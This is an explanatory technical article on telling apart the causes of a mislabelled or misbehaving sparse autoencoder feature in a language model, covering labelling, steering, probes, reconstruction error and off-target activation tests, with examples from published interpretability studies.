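# Telling a faulty sparse autoencoder feature from a faulty model or evaluation

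## Features, labels and the five places where a fault can lie

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers use SAEs for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by examining its internal parts. Each feature usually has a short label, such as "coffee" or "deception", written by a second language model after reading texts on which the feature was active. If the labels are good, a researcher can see which concepts are active while the model reads a prompt, and can strengthen or weaken one of them and see how the output changes. When a feature behaves in a way that doesn't match its label, the cause is hard to identify because several different faults produce the same symptom.

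Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe such a case in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. One of its features is labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". On a test paragraph, the feature fired on exposure in hazardous environments and exposure to new ideas, as the label suggests, but it also fired strongly on a photographer's "perfect exposure", which the label doesn't cover. The researchers then steered the feature down, pushing the model's activity away from it while the model was writing. Given the start of a sentence about the settings a photographer can adjust, the unsteered model continued with "exposure", while the steered model wrote about how a picture looks. On a prompt about chemical experiments, steering replaced advice on protective glasses with advice on pouring and mixing chemicals.

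Ronge and colleagues ask whether the feature lumps several concepts together, whether the label is wrong, or whether the steering failed, and they leave the question open. The photography result counts against failed steering, since steering did remove the word "exposure". The chemistry result is weaker because it rests on one pair of continuations, and neither printed text contains the word. The simplest reading is that the feature tracks the word in every sense and the label covers only some of them, but a feature that mixed several concepts of exposure would have passed and failed on the same texts. A passage about workers breathing asbestos dust, written without the word, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

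Ronge and colleagues used the same setup throughout. They took SAEs for all 32 layers of the model, with 32,768 features per layer, from a public collection called Llama Scope. The labels, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, came from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Continuations ran to 70 tokens with fixed sampling settings. The researchers picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their cases show that such mismatches occur and are easy to find, but not how common they are.

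### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into a probability for each possible next token.

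Most of the individual numbers in these lists do not stand for a single concept. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. This works only if few concepts are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) proposed recovering the directions by training a network to rebuild each activation vector from a few of them.

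The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector **x**, the encoder computes how strongly feature *i* fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that most features are silent on most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by how strongly its feature fired, plus a constant:

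$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Neither term measures whether a feature matches a human concept. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce such matches as a by-product, and it often does.

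The encoder weights ($\mathbf{w}_i$) determine when a feature fires, and a separate set, the decoder weights ($\mathbf{d}_i$), determines what the feature adds to the model's activity. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be equal, partly to avoid having to ask which one defines the feature, but Templeton and colleagues did not. Labels normally come from the texts that make the feature fire, which depend on the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. A label can therefore be right about when a feature fires and still be a poor guide to what steering it does.

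The SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used differ slightly from the equations above. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained them in *Llama Scope*, replacing the penalty with a rule that kept only the 50 strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. After training, they replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 50 features fire on average. Under the original rule, a feature could stay silent merely because 50 others were stronger. The threshold removes this harmless explanation for silence, because it applies to each feature separately.

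Two numbers summarise an SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on a token: about 50 in Llama Scope, and fewer than 300 in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Explained variance is the share of the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, which He and colleagues write as

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}$$

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. Up to 35% may therefore lie outside every feature, and a concept can be in that remainder. An SAE can also miss a rare concept entirely with almost no effect on the average. He et al. also replace the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

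### How a label comes about

Each layer has tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out the standard procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave an explainer model 40 short excerpts with the firing tokens marked, and it wrote a description of what the excerpts had in common. A scorer model then used the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other excerpts.

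The scoring task varies between papers. In simulation, the older form, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In Cunningham and colleagues' list of the first five features of one layer, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, a weak negative correlation. Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the scorer judges whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. A label that captures the words but misses their contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so using both scores is more informative than using either alone.

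A feature's label depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. Paulo et al. found that explainers shown only the strongest activations write concise, specific labels that fail on weaker ones, while excerpts from the whole range can produce labels too broad to mean much. He et al. used the 20 strongest contexts per feature when they rated their own SAEs, and judged about 10% of the features they sampled to be uninterpretable. The "exposure" label may have come about because the strongest excerpts concerned chemicals, noise and formative experiences, and the explainer saw none about cameras.

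This kind of labelling does not work for some features. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words about reputation. The texts on which it fires have no simple common theme except that a word about reputation is likely to come next, so its trigger is harder to describe than its effect. Across the features they tested, those with poor fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to explain.

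Steering supplies the missing half of the evidence. The experimenter adds some amount of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it, and every later layer works on the altered vector. When Templeton and colleagues held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They distinguish the claim that the concept is present whenever the feature fires from the claim that changing the feature produces the relevant behaviour. They found it much harder to measure whether the feature fires on all the text that contains the concept, because such text is difficult to collect without bias.

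### Five faults

When a labelled feature fires in the wrong place, fails to fire, or has no effect when steered, the cause can lie in the model, the dictionary of features, the label, the intervention or the measurement.

*The checkpoint lacks the concept or the behaviour.* A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, such as a base model trained only to predict text or the chat model made from it. If a base model never refuses harmful requests, no feature can switch its refusals off. This matters in practice because people often use SAEs on checkpoints other than the one they were trained on. For example, He and colleagues trained SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and then ran them on the instruction-tuned version. Reconstruction held up on average in nearly every layer, but individual features may still have changed roles.

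*The dictionary has no clean feature for the concept.* Here the model represents the concept, but the SAE has failed to isolate it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE, which had 34 million features. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In Llama Scope, the larger SAE for one middle layer has a feature for Brexit, but the closest feature in the smaller one is a general feature for historical movements. A researcher who steers that general feature to influence Brexit is not targeting Brexit specifically, even if the feature's label is accurate. A dictionary can also fail by merging several unrelated things into one feature. When a concept has no feature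 of its own, the SAE may still capture the information, since several broader features can identify the concept together.

*The label misdescribes a sound feature.* In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature for the idiom "under someone's belt" that had been labelled "belt". Nothing is wrong with the feature, but text about belts in general does not reliably activate it. Ronge and colleagues found a "coffee" feature that turned out to track the letters "coff". A label can also match the text that activates a feature but miss part of how the feature affects the model's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined features that activated most strongly on disclaimers in which a model identifies itself as an AI. Steering these features also brought out a second style, which was a contemplative voice in one small model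 and a collective "we" in another.

*The experimenter made the intervention badly.* The push may be too weak, or so strong that the text becomes incoherent, or it may be applied at the wrong layer or with the wrong sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) documents a sign error in an audit of SAE features against known true ones. The audit reasonably ignored sign when matching learned directions to true features, because a direction and its opposite fit equally well. But the first steering code then pushed every matched unit with the same sign. In one check, the learned direction was opposite to the true feature, so the push led into the region where the output function clips everything to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Anyone who saw only that number would have concluded that a correctly matched feature had no causal role.

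*The evaluation mismeasures.* The test texts may be wrongly annotated, the model that grades the outputs may miss the change, or the score may track something other than the property of interest. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficient used to select features was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the measured effect of steering them, and it had the opposite sign for between 21% and 50% of the pairs. The coefficient therefore cannot be read as the size of a steering effect. The steering was deliberately tiny, changing an answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so we cannot infer from these results what stronger steering would do.

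### What each fault predicts

The faults can be told apart because they should produce different results across tests. Besides firing and steering, the table includes a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations, without an SAE, to detect the concept. Each entry assumes that only one fault is present.

| Fault | Firing | Probe on raw activations | Steering | Repeat on another layer or model |
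|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint lacks the concept or behaviour | Silent or erratic if the concept is missing; can look normal if only the behaviour is | Near chance if the concept is missing; can succeed if only the behaviour is | The intended behaviour does not change at any usable strength | Works on a checkpoint that shows the behaviour |
| Dictionary has no clean feature | Fires on only part of the concept, or on unrelated things too | Succeeds | Partial effect, or several topics move together | A larger or retrained SAE on the same checkpoint may have a better feature |
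| Label misdescribes the feature | Follows a consistent pattern that differs from the label | Succeeds, but disagrees with the feature about which texts count | Consistent effect that fits a corrected label | Features with the same label behave differently |
| Intervention badly made | Fits the label | Succeeds | No effect, reversed effect or broken text, until someone corrects the sign, strength or position | Fails wherever the same code and settings go |
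| Evaluation mismeasures | Looks right by eye and scores badly, or the reverse | Score changes when someone corrects the annotations | The text changes and the score does not, or a random push scores as well | The anomaly follows the test set or the grader |

A probe helps show whether a concept is missing from the model or only from the SAE's dictionary. If a probe detects the concept but no feature does, this suggests that the model has the information and the SAE lost it. But the probe may instead be detecting something that accompanies the concept in its training texts, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

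A steering test that shows no effect on one prompt is compatible with every row of the table. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can contribute coherently to the output without making the same words more likely in every context. Testing a single context can therefore miss a real effect, and so can averaging over many.

Comparisons within the firing column can be finer than the table allows. Puri and colleagues score each pair of feature and label on four scales. Clarity is high if text written to fit the label activates the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness is high if, in natural text, passages with the concept activate the feature more strongly than passages without it. Purity falls when unrelated passages also produce strong activations. Faithfulness measures how far steering can raise the share of outputs that mention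 the concept, from 0 for no increase to 1 when every output mentions it. The "belt" feature scored low on clarity and high on responsiveness and purity, which indicates that its label is close but imprecise. Another feature had a label that caught its main concept, but it scored low on purity because it also responded to other things. This is a fault of the dictionary, at least if each feature is supposed to represent one concept. A longer label that covered everything would still satisfy their measure, which tests only whether the description is complete.

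### Faults in combination, and the order of tests

Real cases often have more than one fault, and one can hide another. If the label is wrong and the grader counts only mentions of the labelled concept, an effective intervention scores zero. The experimenter may then increase its strength until the text becomes incoherent, which makes the intervention faulty too.

*FADE*, by Puri and colleagues, compares existing Neuronpedia labels with new ones written using better prompts, for SAEs with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. On a sample of about a thousand features, the new labels raised average clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The SAEs were unchanged, so the old labels accounted for at least that much of the mismatch. Faithfulness, which measures the effects of steering, stayed at 0.17. That low score could come from features with little influence, a poorly chosen range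 of steering strengths, labels that describe what activates a feature when its effect is something else, or the grading. The measure also doesn't check whether steered text is still coherent, and it can't detect features that suppress a concept. A score of 0.17 is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to judge SAEs in general.

The sensible order of tests depends partly on their cost. Checking where a feature fires takes one pass of the model over some text, and twenty well-chosen sentences can be enough to show within minutes that a label is wrong. Steering requires new text for every prompt, strength and control, which a person or a model then has to grade. Training another SAE to see whether a better feature exists costs far more still. Methods of scoring labels also vary widely in cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with an open 70-billion-parameter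 model would cost $676 by fuzzing and $18,700 by the slowest form of simulation.

The order of the tests depends more on which tests rely on others than on how much work each takes. A steering experiment on the wrong checkpoint, or with an SAE attached to the wrong layer, gives no evidence about the feature, however many prompts it uses. A wrong label makes it unclear what effect the steering should have had. So the checks on the model and the installation come before the checks on firing, and both come before any conclusion from steering. The main exception is the evaluation. Its faults can distort results at every stage, and looking at the raw texts and outputs behind a surprising score takes so little time that there is no reason to leave it until last.

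## Checking the model and the installation first

The first check, which needs no SAE, is to run the unmodified checkpoint on the test prompts with the sampling settings planned for the experiment and count how often the behaviour occurs. Steering can't reduce a behaviour that never occurs or increase one that occurs on every prompt, so in those cases the measured effect is zero whatever the feature does. A model that refuses none of 50 harmful requests may still refuse up to about 6% of such requests (the 95% upper limit), and detecting a feature's effect on a rate that low would take far more than 50 prompts.

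The choice of checkpoint matters most for behaviours that arise late in training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, note that fine-tuning introduces many of the behaviours that interpretability researchers care about. The right checkpoint for studying these is usually the chat model. It needs the prompt format it was trained with, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Without these markers, the model may continue the user's text instead of answering it, and this alone can lower the count of refusals.

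The count should also distinguish the behaviour from the concept. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well SAE features detect harmful requests. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user intended harm, even when a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's training) had stopped the model from refusing. A feature for harmful intent that fires on a jailbroken prompt is working correctly, even though the model doesn't refuse. Labelling prompts by whether the model refused would wrongly count this as a false alarm.

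### Does the SAE belong to this model, layer and position?

An SAE works only on activations from the checkpoint, layer and point within that layer it was trained on. Many mistakes come from layer numbering, because the residual stream leaving layer 15 is the same vector that enters layer 16, and software packages label it differently. Others come from scaling, because some SAEs need activations multiplied by a constant that sets their average length. Without that constant, nearly every feature fires too much or too little.

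Most of these mistakes show up in L0, explained variance, or the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The test is to compute all three on a few thousand tokens of the kind of text the SAE's makers used, compare them with the published values, and then repeat on the experiment's text. If the first comparison fails, the installation is probably wrong. If only the second fails, the SAE works but performs poorly on this text.

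Two details can spoil the comparison. Explained variance has more than one definition. The formula in *Llama Scope* divides the error by the squared length of the activation, while others first subtract the average activation, which makes the denominator smaller and the score lower. And many publications report the loss only as a percentage recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}}$$

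Here $L_{clean}$ is the normal loss, $L_{SAE}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{zero}$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. Setting a whole residual stream to zero ruins the model, so the denominator is huge and a high percentage is easy to reach. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, an open model, the clean loss on ordinary text was 1.70 and the loss with zeros was 10.37. An SAE that recovered 90% would leave the loss at 2.57, which raises the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of about 5 equally likely tokens to about 13. The increase in loss is a much better number to compare.

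These figures are useful for detecting problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed several SAEs through training and found that reconstruction error separated them more cleanly and steadily than any other quality score. But good figures are only weak evidence that individual features are sound. In a synthetic test with known true features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

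### Using a base model's SAE on the chat model

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on its chat version. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of each model in three base-chat pairs, then swapped the SAEs within each pair. The table gives results for two of the chat models on the Pile, a public collection of mixed text. The loss without an SAE, which is the lowest possible, is in brackets.

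| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.78 (1.70) |
| Mistral-7B | base | 126 | 60.9% | 1.80 (1.70) |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 60 | 79.1% | 3.19 (3.13) |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 219 | −1,499% | 10.12 (3.13) |

The borrowed SAE was slightly worse and slightly less sparse on Mistral, and the results were similar on the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B. On Gemma it failed completely, with a squared error about sixteen times the variance it was supposed to explain. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the weights of the two Gemma versions, which differ far more than is usual between a base model and its chat version. Anyone who computed the three numbers would notice a failure of that size, but someone who only looked at which features fired would see hundreds of them and might try to explain why the "refusal"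 feature had become so noisy.

The averages in the table exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, most often the start-of-text token. Including them lowers the explained variance of the borrowed Mistral SAE from 61% to 32%. A bad average is therefore a reason to check the error token by token before discarding the SAE. The repair also takes little training. Five million tokens of further training on the chat model's activations brought the base SAE close to one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

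Ordinary web-style text is an easy test for a chat model's SAE. When Kissane and colleagues had the Mistral chat model answer about 50 instructions and spliced the SAEs in during its answers, the loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat SAE and to 0.49 with the base SAE. Both increases are several times those on the Pile, and the gap between the two SAEs is small by comparison, so the kind of text mattered more than which checkpoint the SAE came from.

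Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that SAEs transferred poorly for Gemma-2b and well for Mistral-7B, and concluded that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. It also found signs that some individual features transfer in Gemma-2b even though the SAE as a whole transfers poorly.

The averages can also hold up while the features that matter for chat are missing, which is harder to notice. Google's public SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 were trained on that model's activations, but only on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, never on the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had not learned chat-specific concepts, so they retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both versions detected harmful intent better than the originals,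 by about the same amount, but closed only about half the gap to a plain probe. The researchers recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on some chat data. If a feature for a chat behaviour looks faulty in an SAE that wasn't trained on chat replies, this is the easiest thing to try before concluding that SAEs can't isolate the concept.

### How reconstruction error puts the blame on a feature

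Even a correctly installed SAE disturbs the model when its reconstruction replaces the real activation. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, measured how much in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on 2 million tokens. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability the untouched model gives to token $t$ as the next one and $Q(t)$ is its probability after the replacement. It is zero if nothing changes. Gurnee compared the reconstruction with a random vector at exactly the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. For SAEs on the output of the attention layers, which contribute only a part of the stream, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced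 the activation at a single token, so it did not come from errors piling up along the text.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, questioned the random baseline behind Gurnee's apparent evidence that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, so most pointed in directions the model doesn't use. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and perturbed activations along the difference between the two. Against this baseline, SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful on average, although the comparison still varied from layer to layer. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents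 in GPT-2*, likewise found GPT-2 more sensitive to perturbations towards real activations than to perturbations in random directions.

The reply answers the charge that SAE errors are peculiar. It doesn't make them smaller, and for a diagnosis their size is what counts. Some steering code runs the activation $\mathbf{x}$ through the SAE, changes one feature, and passes the decoded vector on. If it adds $\alpha$ times the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the model receives

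$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i - (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

The last term is the reconstruction error, which is present even when $\alpha$ is zero. With 69% of the variance explained, its typical length is about $\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$ times the activation's typical distance from its mean. A comparison with the untouched model therefore mixes the error's effects with the feature's. A harmless feature can then seem to damage the text, or a larger effect from the error can hide a small real one. To avoid this, the code can add the error back, which leaves just $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$, or the experimenter can use a run with the unmodified reconstruction as the baseline. Adding the error back is better if the question is what the feature does in the real model.

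Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear map, for SAEs on two sizes of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They could predict about half of the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The predictable part seems to contain features that the SAE has not yet learned, since it shrinks as SAEs get wider. At a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant with width in the middle layers they studied. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size,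 so neither can be ignored as noise.

Engels and colleagues also found that large and small SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens badly. A wider SAE may add the missing feature, but it is unlikely to fix a passage that the smaller one reconstructs badly throughout. When a feature fails to fire, the useful measure is the reconstruction error on the token where it should have fired, compared with the error on similar tokens where it did fire. Engels and colleagues skipped the first 200 tokens of every passage because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct, so short test prompts can make an SAE look better than it will on a long conversation.

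### Does a probe find the concept?

The probe is a logistic regression trained on the model's activations at the SAE's layer to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. The probe and the feature then each score held-out texts. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. As a control, a probe refit with shuffled labels should have a held-out AUC of about 0.5, which is chance. Repeating the fit with several random seeds shows how large a difference has to be to be reliable. Chanin reran one benchmark on an unchanged SAE and found that a difference in the average accuracy of single-feature probes had to be at least 0.035 to be reliable with five datasets, but only 0.004 with 113.

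If the probe and the feature both succeed, the model has the information and the feature responds to it. The next things to check are the label, the intervention and the evaluation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong label. One Gemma feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

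Agreement can also come from an accidental pattern in the texts. Smith and colleagues found that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. In the Kantamneni study, a feature that fired mainly on punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. The plain probe on that dataset was also most active on punctuation. Testing on texts from a second source helps guard against this.

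When only the probe succeeds, the fault is probably in the SAE, but this result is too common to be strong evidence against any one feature. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether one sentence follows from another, and trained probes on the last token of each text in Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two groups. The researchers compared them with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, they selected the best method for each task on validation data and then reported its score on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including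 SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when there were few examples, unbalanced groups or wrong labels, although a small set of meaningful features should have had an advantage under those conditions.

The same study shows how much the result depends on which tokens each method can use, so a fair diagnosis gives the probe and the feature the same tokens. Last-token SAE probes beat the raw-activation methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over the whole text, they won on 19.6% of the 60 datasets tested. When the researchers also gave the raw-activation probes a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

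Smith and colleagues found the gap between probes and autoencoder features on a concept that matters for safety. Using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts similar to the training ones and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 features could fit it, but their performance dropped more than the probe's on the unfamiliar prompts, although the team had expected it to drop less.

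When only the probe succeeds, a simple follow-up is to train another probe on the SAE's reconstruction. If the second probe does as well as the first, the SAE has kept the information but spread it over several features. If it does worse, some of the information has gone into the reconstruction error. On the unfamiliar prompts, Smith and colleagues measured a drop in probe performance of 0.048 for the original SAEs and 0.039 after chat fine-tuning. These drops are small compared with the single feature's failure, so most of the information the first probe used survived reconstruction but was not captured by any one feature. They offer several explanations without choosing between them. The SAE may have learned the concept badly, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many smaller cues and the SAE is not at fault.

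Sometimes the search misses a good feature that is in the dictionary. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that tell whether a model can answer a question from the text it has been given. They searched Google's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 with 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test, half of them unanswerable. At layer 31, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on further SQuAD questions, against 0.9 for the probe. Results varied on other datasets. Features found this way did badly on yes-or-no questions, while the probe did badly on questions about celebrities. Layer 20 had good features for the yes-or-no, equation and celebrity questions, but the SQuAD search had picked different ones. Combining more features improved the SQuAD score but didn't raise scores on the other datasets above those of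 the best single feature. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search on the texts where the failure occurred before concluding that a concept has no feature.

If only the feature succeeds, something is usually wrong with the probe. A feature's encoder direction is a linear probe, so a trained probe with enough good data should do about as well. Too few examples or wrong labels can prevent that. Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that CoLA had labeled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the official labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature did considerably better than the plain probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. A probe can also do worse than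 the feature when it is trained on one kind of text and tested on another, as with the Heindrich celebrity questions.

If neither succeeds, the model may lack the concept, or the probe may be applied in the wrong place. Heindrich and colleagues found answerability in equations much easier to detect at layer 31 than at layer 20. Testing every layer takes little compute because one pass of the model produces the activations for all of them, and a probe that can use every token can detect information that sits early in the text. If the behaviour check showed that the model acts on the distinction, the model must contain the information, so a failed probe means that the layer, the token or the linear form is wrong. A missing concept is the best explanation only when the behaviour is absent too.

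Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the negative results mostly concern concepts the researcher already knew, and that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. They may well be right, but someone diagnosing a labelled feature already has a known concept, so the probe is still the fair comparison. However, the model may not use what the probe finds. When a model processes a harmful request, its activations also carry traces of the request's length, topic and tone, and a probe can classify well from those without detecting whatever makes the model refuse. A feature that ignores those cues may then be the better guide to the model, even though the probe's high score makes the feature look faulty. Finding out requires changing the activation along the probe's direction and along the feature's, and comparing what the model does.

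## Testing whether the feature fires outside its label

If the SAE fits the model and a probe finds the concept, the next step is to test for off-target activations, where the feature fires on text that doesn't contain what its label names. This test involves no steering, so a high rate of off-target activations points to a problem with the label, the dictionary or the test texts.

The test goes back to work on a very small language model, with a single layer, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of their features seemed to fire on Arabic script. To check this over millions of tokens, they scored each piece of text $s$ by how much likelier it would be in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole:

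$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Arabic script was therefore almost 200 times as common among the weakest firings as in the training data, although three-quarters of those firings were on other text.

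Bricken and colleagues chose features for which such a formula was easy to write. There is no comparable formula for text about neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 firings per feature. A grade of 0 meant the label had nothing to do with the text, and a 3 meant it cleanly described the words on which the feature fired. Both groups use "specificity" for the share of firings that are correct, which statisticians call precision. In statistics, specificity is the share of texts lacking the concept that do not make the feature fire. The two numbers can differ greatly for rare concepts.

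In Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all of the strongest feature activations fitted their labels, but weaker ones fitted less well. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation may represent low confidence, or that the feature may respond weakly to related things, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does to other San Francisco landmarks. They also suggest that the SAE may have separated the concepts badly, or that the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak activations.

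*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted online, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Claude graded the median text where the Golden Gate feature fires as "irrelevant", and by the critic's reading of the graph, under 10% of the firings fit the name. One reply was that strong activations matter more because removing them does more damage to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues had made a similar point by showing that most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text when they weighted each firing by its strength. The weighted figure is better for explaining what the model does, but the unweighted figure is the one to use for an alarm that goes off whenever a "deception" feature fires, because even a weak firing sets it off.

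### Running the test

The first step is to write down, before looking at any activations, which texts should make the feature fire if the label is right. For a feature labelled "coffee", this means deciding whether to count "espresso", the German word for coffee, and a passage about a café where nobody drinks anything. Someone who makes these decisions after seeing the results can make almost any pattern fit the label.

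The second step is to collect three kinds of text: passages that fit the label, near misses and random passages. A near miss shares something with the concept but doesn't contain it. For coffee, it could share the spelling ("coffin"), the topic (a passage about tea) or the sentence frame ("a cup of soup"). Templeton and colleagues used near misses to settle on the label "code error" for a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. The feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector, and it fired on division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code".

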